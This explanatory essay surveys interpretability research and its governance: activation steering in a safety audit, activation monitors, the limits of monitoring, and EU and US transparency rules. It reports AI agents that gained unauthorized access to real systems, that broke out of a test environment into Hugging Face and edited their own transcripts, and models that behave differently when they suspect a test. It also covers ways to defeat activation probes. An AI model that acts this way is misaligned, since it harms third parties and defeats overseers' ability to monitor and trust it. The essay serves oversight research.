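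Representation finetuning grew out of experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by replacing part of an activation. It leaves all the weights alone and trains a small change to the activation $h$ at chosen layers and positions:

$$h' = h + R^\top (A h + b - R h)$$

The matrix $R$ selects a few directions in $h$, and $Ah + b$ is the new content for them. Everything outside those directions stays the same. In its first tests in 2024, the method trained far fewer parameters than LoRA, the parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning that *AxBench* also tested. It did better than LoRA on common-sense questions and worse on arithmetic. In *AxBench* a year later, a single-direction version did worse at steering than both LoRA and prompting. The finding about activations therefore led to a more efficient method that sometimes performs better, but ordinary methods remain strong competitors.

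The clearest gain that Orgad and colleagues report comes from selecting training data. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. After removing those demonstrations, they matched or exceeded the best previous results with 33% of the original data. It is unclear whether this would work for language models, whose training data is far larger. The method also requires less understanding of the network than model editing does.

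Interpretability can sometimes improve human performance too. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts unknown to human players from a chess program and taught them to players. Orgad and colleagues say that successes like these are a relatively small fraction of the interpretability literature.

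## Who has made interpretability a priority, and for what purpose?

Academics who review the field mostly ask for explanations that help people outside AI research. In medicine, they want doctors to be able to trust a model's advice and take responsibility for it, and Cambria and colleagues want explanations that people without technical training can follow. AI companies also fund research on model internals, mainly to help their own staff decide whether a model is safe to release and find out what went wrong when it misbehaves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, auditing and controlling AI systems among the purposes of such research. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities helped write it.

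A company can therefore spend heavily on interpretability without addressing the reviewers' complaint. A monitor that reads activations might stop a model from recommending a dangerous dose, but it doesn't explain the recommendations that reach the doctor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), makes the best-known case for this kind of research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that tests of behaviour can't show whether a model deceives people, because a deceptive model may behave well during a test. He compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Seeing inside a model might let developers block jailbreaks systematically, instead of finding them one at a time as they do today. Anthropic also hoped to win customers in industries that place a high value on explanations, and this commercial motive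 comes closest to what the reviewers want.

Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would find most of a model's flaws. In one practice exercise, a team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools, but the exercise does not show whether they needed those tools.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

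In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They now pick problems that they think matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests connected to the real goal. Success on a proxy task should convince the researchers that they are closer to that goal.

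Their main example is a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, summarizes the figures from Anthropic's own report. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios that were meant to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that might carry this suspicion. In the simplest cases they compared the activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario with those for a sentence introducing a real one. They then steered the model away from the difference while it worked, which in general form is

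$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model voiced less suspicion. With some directions, harmful actions returned in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Random directions had neither effect, so the harmful actions were not just a result of disturbing the network.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's tests had been measuring whether the model recognized a test, and that interpretability researchers fixed them. The roughly 8% rate they quote is from the top of the range, so it overstates what steering usually revealed. Anthropic was also more cautious about the cause. Its researchers think that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. Still, the unsteered test gave a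 result of zero, and anyone relying on it would have been too confident.

In a talk on the change of course, Nanda pointed out that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The team now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought first, and designing a new method only if these fail.

The team's other reasons come from its own research. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders to find out whether they could make any activation readable, and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Six months after the first prominent results, the researchers had learned little about whether this was possible. They could lower the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be. They learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful prompts, where the autoencoders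 mostly disappointed. They also concluded that the field's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. In an interview about "the race to read AI minds", Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

Nanda and colleagues don't ask others to abandon the ambitious goal, and they accept curiosity-driven research if it has a time limit and ends in a practical check. Some readers objected that the team was settling for small reductions in risk when it should try to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem. A defender replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps. The objection would be stronger if researchers could tell whether the ambitious programme was succeeding, but the team found no way to do this in its work on autoencoders.

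*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, argues that interpretability work has to compete with methods that take fewer resources and use only a model's inputs and outputs. The work that survives is the work that gets better results than those methods, even if it taught nobody how the model functions. In the Sonnet audit, for example, researchers could make the model less likely to identify a test without working out how it identified one.

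### Anthropic's monitors and investigations

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including studies that describe a model's thinking at levels of detail other than single components.

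One reason to prioritise interpretability is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic is building production monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

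Anthropic had already used such a tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it never wrote this. They corroborated the findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so that it pursued aims its developers would not want. Agents given the descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

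A tool that would be a poor main defence can still be useful in an audit, because an auditor has time to check each finding. Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. If it catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, it produces about 10,080 alarms, of which only 80 are genuine, and misses 20 cases. These rates are hypothetical and are not Anthropic's figures for its monitors, but the same problem arises with any monitor for rare behaviour.

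The other new priority is investigating misbehaviour after it happens. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A third party's misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. In August, the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. In all these cases, the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

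Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the situation drove its decision. For example, an investigator might need to know whether a model treated a real server as part of the exercise. A log of its commands would be the same either way, but its activations might differ.

Other investigators have worked without this evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and Henry found none of them in OpenAI's 51-page report. A word search can't rule out unpublished work,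 and Henry, who builds probes, has a stake in the subject. But METR also reported that it couldn't query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers couldn't either.

The incident supports both monitoring what models write in their reasoning and developing ways to read their activations. OpenAI stated that its usual monitor for written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running. Switching it on would have been far easier than developing a new method for reading activations. However, the agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small, successful edits in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence from activations would have helped check the transcripts, because an agent can't change a record of its activations by editing its transcript.

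### What governments ask for

The White House treated interpretability as a research problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the agency behind the earlier explainable AI programme. It also recommends prioritising these subjects in federal research, but does not oblige companies to explain their models.

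Britain's AISI is interested in interpretability for oversight, so that people can detect mistakes and unauthorized actions by AI agents in settings such as critical infrastructure and financial services. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems, several of which concern transparency. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

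| Duty under the EU AI Act | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model and publish a summary of its training data | Developer of the model | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider of a chatbot or similar system | August 2026 |
| Make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret and use the output properly | Provider of the system | December 2027 or August 2028, under the agreement |
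| Explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, on request | Organization that used the system to decide | Depends on the high-risk rules |

As of late 2026, the duties in force mostly concern disclosure and documentation. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't require them to use interpretability for this. The last duty in the table most resembles what the reviewers want. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems take effect.

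None of these duties requires anyone to understand how a network computes its output. For example, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, and by the same standard, neither would a complete and faithful record of every activation. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation and requires no access to the model's internals.

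American lending rules require a bank that refuses credit to give specific reasons, which must describe the factors it actually considered. Amodei calls such rules a legal obstacle to using AI for mortgage assessments. A bank can't comply just by asking an LLM to write a convincing letter, because the letter may give reasons that played no part in the decision. To find the real reasons, the bank could change one detail of the application at a time and run the model again, but this, like any counterfactual test, might miss details that matter only in combination. Knowledge of the model's internals could help the bank check its explanation, though the applicant would not need to see that information.

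A law could go further and require companies to examine a model's internals before releasing it. Amodei opposed this in 2025, arguing that the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what the law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. His own company would have to obey the stricter law, so this position suits it, but the argument still seems sound at the end of 2026. The tools' own developers don't trust them as a main defence, so a law requiring their use could produce certificates that mean very little.

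### How much priority does it deserve?

The strongest opposition to Amodei's programme came a month after his essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that LLMs are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce behaviour that none shows alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If such a short description captured the model, they reason, developers could have built something much smaller in the first place. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

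Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. In 2023, for instance, DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, handled one task. They needed months to find the parts that seemed responsible, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on a decade of such research as "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

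A model's size is a convincing reason to doubt that a short explanation could cover everything it does. It is a weaker reason to doubt that researchers can answer a narrow question, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested, because the answer can be short however large the model is. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside models through representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and doesn't try to trace each mechanism. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

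The Sonnet 4.5 audit used a very similar method, so it counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's dismissal of the field only if that method is called mechanistic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues say their new approach is broader than that term. Both laboratories have in effect moved towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position on method, while continuing to invest in research on models' internals.

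Cammarata offers the main evidence that the ambitious goal may still be possible. He trained an improved version of an old image model at sizes spanning a factor of 300, and found it broadly readable at every size. Smaller versions used coarser concepts, for example representing many kinds of car with a single neuron, rather than mixing unrelated ones. So size alone need not make a network's parts unreadable. But this finding doesn't resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's main concern, which is how the parts interact.

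Nanda takes a middle position in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, where he recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards. In a passage that Henry quotes, he writes that it adds value if it has some signal and "is de-correlated", even if it misses many things. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20 of 100 harmful actions, and an activation monitor catches only half of the 100. Using both reduces the misses to 10 if their errors are independent, but the activation monitor adds nothing if it also misses those 20.

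This makes the case for interpretability depend on something researchers can measure. A monitor that reads activations has a good chance of making different mistakes from one that reads the model's written reasoning, since it doesn't rely on that text. This independence may not last. Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Developers who train a model against their activation monitor could make the monitor unreliable, just as penalties make written reasoning unreliable.

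If a method accounts for only part of a model's activations, failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda therefore doubts that interpretability will ever provide the robust guarantees some people want. Wiblin, summarizing their interview, describes the most ambitious version of interpretability as "probably dead".

Amodei is more hopeful in his essay. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he worries that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive sooner, as early as 2026 or 2027. He wants Google DeepMind, OpenAI and academic researchers to work more on interpretability, and he supports restricting chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two could give the research more time. He also argues that every advance improves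 the chance of finding a problem, so the research can be useful without complete success.

This last argument is compatible with Nanda's, and it holds up better than the bet does against the criticism from Hendrycks and Hiscott. It also fits the two laboratories' recent choices, since both now look for partial results that help with current models. Amodei made the more specific commitment that by 2027 Anthropic would reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He said that researchers had found about 30 million features in one of the company's models, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Weeks before 2027, Anthropic's team was still unwilling to rely on its tools as the main defence.
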